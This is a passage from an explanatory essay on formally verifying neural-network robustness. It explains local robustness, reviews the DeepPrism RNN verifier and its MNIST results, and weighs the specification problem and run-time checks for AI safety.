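His connection with ECNU's recent work on verifying AI is mainly institutional. In such work, researchers most often try to prove local robustness. A system is locally robust at an input x, for a distance ε, if it makes the same decision for every input within ε of x. "Within ε" usually means that each number in the input changes by at most ε.

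Suppose a system reads two numbers, a and b, calculates 2a − b + 0.5, and answers "yes" if the score is positive. At (1, 1) the score is 1.5. If each number may shift by up to 0.2, the worst case is a = 0.8 and b = 1.2, which gives 0.9. The answer is therefore "yes" for all of the infinitely many inputs in that range, without any of them being tested. If each number may shift by up to 0.6, the worst case is a = 0.4 and b = 1.6, which gives −0.3, so the answer changes. For shifts of up to ε, the lowest score is 1.5 − 3ε, so the answer stays "yes" for any ε below 0.5.

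Neural networks are harder to check because their calculations are nonlinear. *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) deals with recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and retain information from earlier steps. Four of the five authors give the key laboratory as their address. He Jifeng is not an author. One of the four is named Min Zhang, a common name, and the paper shows no link between this author and He Jifeng other than the laboratory.

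At each step these networks multiply two curved functions, which produces a curved surface. The researchers' tool, DeepPrism, places one flat plane above the surface and another below it. It can then calculate with the planes much as in the example above, and carry the limits through the network to the final scores. If those limits guarantee that the correct answer scores highest, the tool has proved the network robust at that input. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the network may be fragile or the planes may be too loose.

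The quality of the planes therefore matters a great deal. Together with four vertical sides, the two planes enclose a block with a sloping top and bottom, and DeepPrism looks for the planes that minimise

α × (gap between the planes at the centre) + (1 − α) × (total tilt)

The gap determines the block's volume. The tilt, which stands in for surface area, is the sum of how far each plane's corners lie above or below its centre. The researchers tried values of α in steps of 0.001 and chose 0.674.

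Lin and colleagues criticise an earlier tool, Prover, for choosing the two planes separately. But their own formula splits into separate parts for the upper and lower planes, so choosing the planes separately would give the same answer. The improvement more likely comes from the penalty on tilt, and perhaps also from a measure of the gap that does not depend on sampled points.

The improvement itself is large on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. These are the percentages of test images for which each tool proved robustness at ε = 0.012:

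| Network | RNN-Guard | Prover | DeepPrism |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 steps, 32 units, 1 layer | 40 | 45 | 83 |
| 4 steps, 32 units, 3 layers | 20 | 25 | 59 |
| 4 steps, 128 units, 1 layer | 62 | 86 | 93 |
| 7 steps, 32 units, 1 layer | 7 | 14 | 53 |

If pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, a shift of 0.012 is hard to see, because it is only about three steps on the usual 255-step scale. For the network in the top row, DeepPrism took about a fifth longer than Prover.

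DeepPrism's advantage over Prover was smaller in other tests. At the smallest disturbance tested in each, DeepPrism verified 46 per cent of inputs from one set of spoken commands, against Prover's 44, and 84 per cent of film reviews, against 77. The researchers also tried dividing each surface into pieces and fitting planes to every piece. This gave much better results at large disturbances but took longer, and it left little difference between DeepPrism and Prover.

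### The missing specification

A sceptic can still doubt that formal methods will do much for AI safety, because a proof needs a precise specification to check a system against. For a train controller, the specification can be that the doors stay shut while the train is moving. Nobody has a comparable formula for "human values", which He Jifeng made central to alignment in his 2023 talk.

FREPA strengthens the objection. Its engineers worked in a field with physical, measurable goals, yet their requirements contained fatal errors. Ten of the 12 practitioners surveyed complained that writing properties in formal logic was difficult. Honesty and fairness are much harder to specify than physical goals.

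Local robustness partly avoids the problem, because the developer needs only a distance and a correct answer for each test input, not a general definition of a handwritten seven. But it leaves out many other properties, such as fairness. Biased lending software may keep rejecting an applicant after every small change to the application, in which case its decision is robust but still unfair.

Developers can verify something useful without first specifying all human values. They can prove bounded properties, such as robustness within a stated distance. They can verify code that a language model writes, regardless of how the model produced it, if somebody has specified what the code should do. They can also put a small conventional program between an AI system and the equipment it controls. Such a program could block any command to open a train's doors while the speed sensor shows movement.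 Engineers could verify that rule without understanding the neural network, although the check would still depend on the sensor being accurate.

This reply is convincing for actions with clear limits. A run-time check can stop an AI assistant from paying more than an agreed sum, but it cannot determine whether the assistant's financial advice is honest. DeepPrism supports only the part of the reply about bounded properties, and only for small networks. The largest network in the table has a single layer of 128 units and is far smaller than any large language model. Even among these networks, adding layers or steps sharply reduced the share of inputs the tool could verify.
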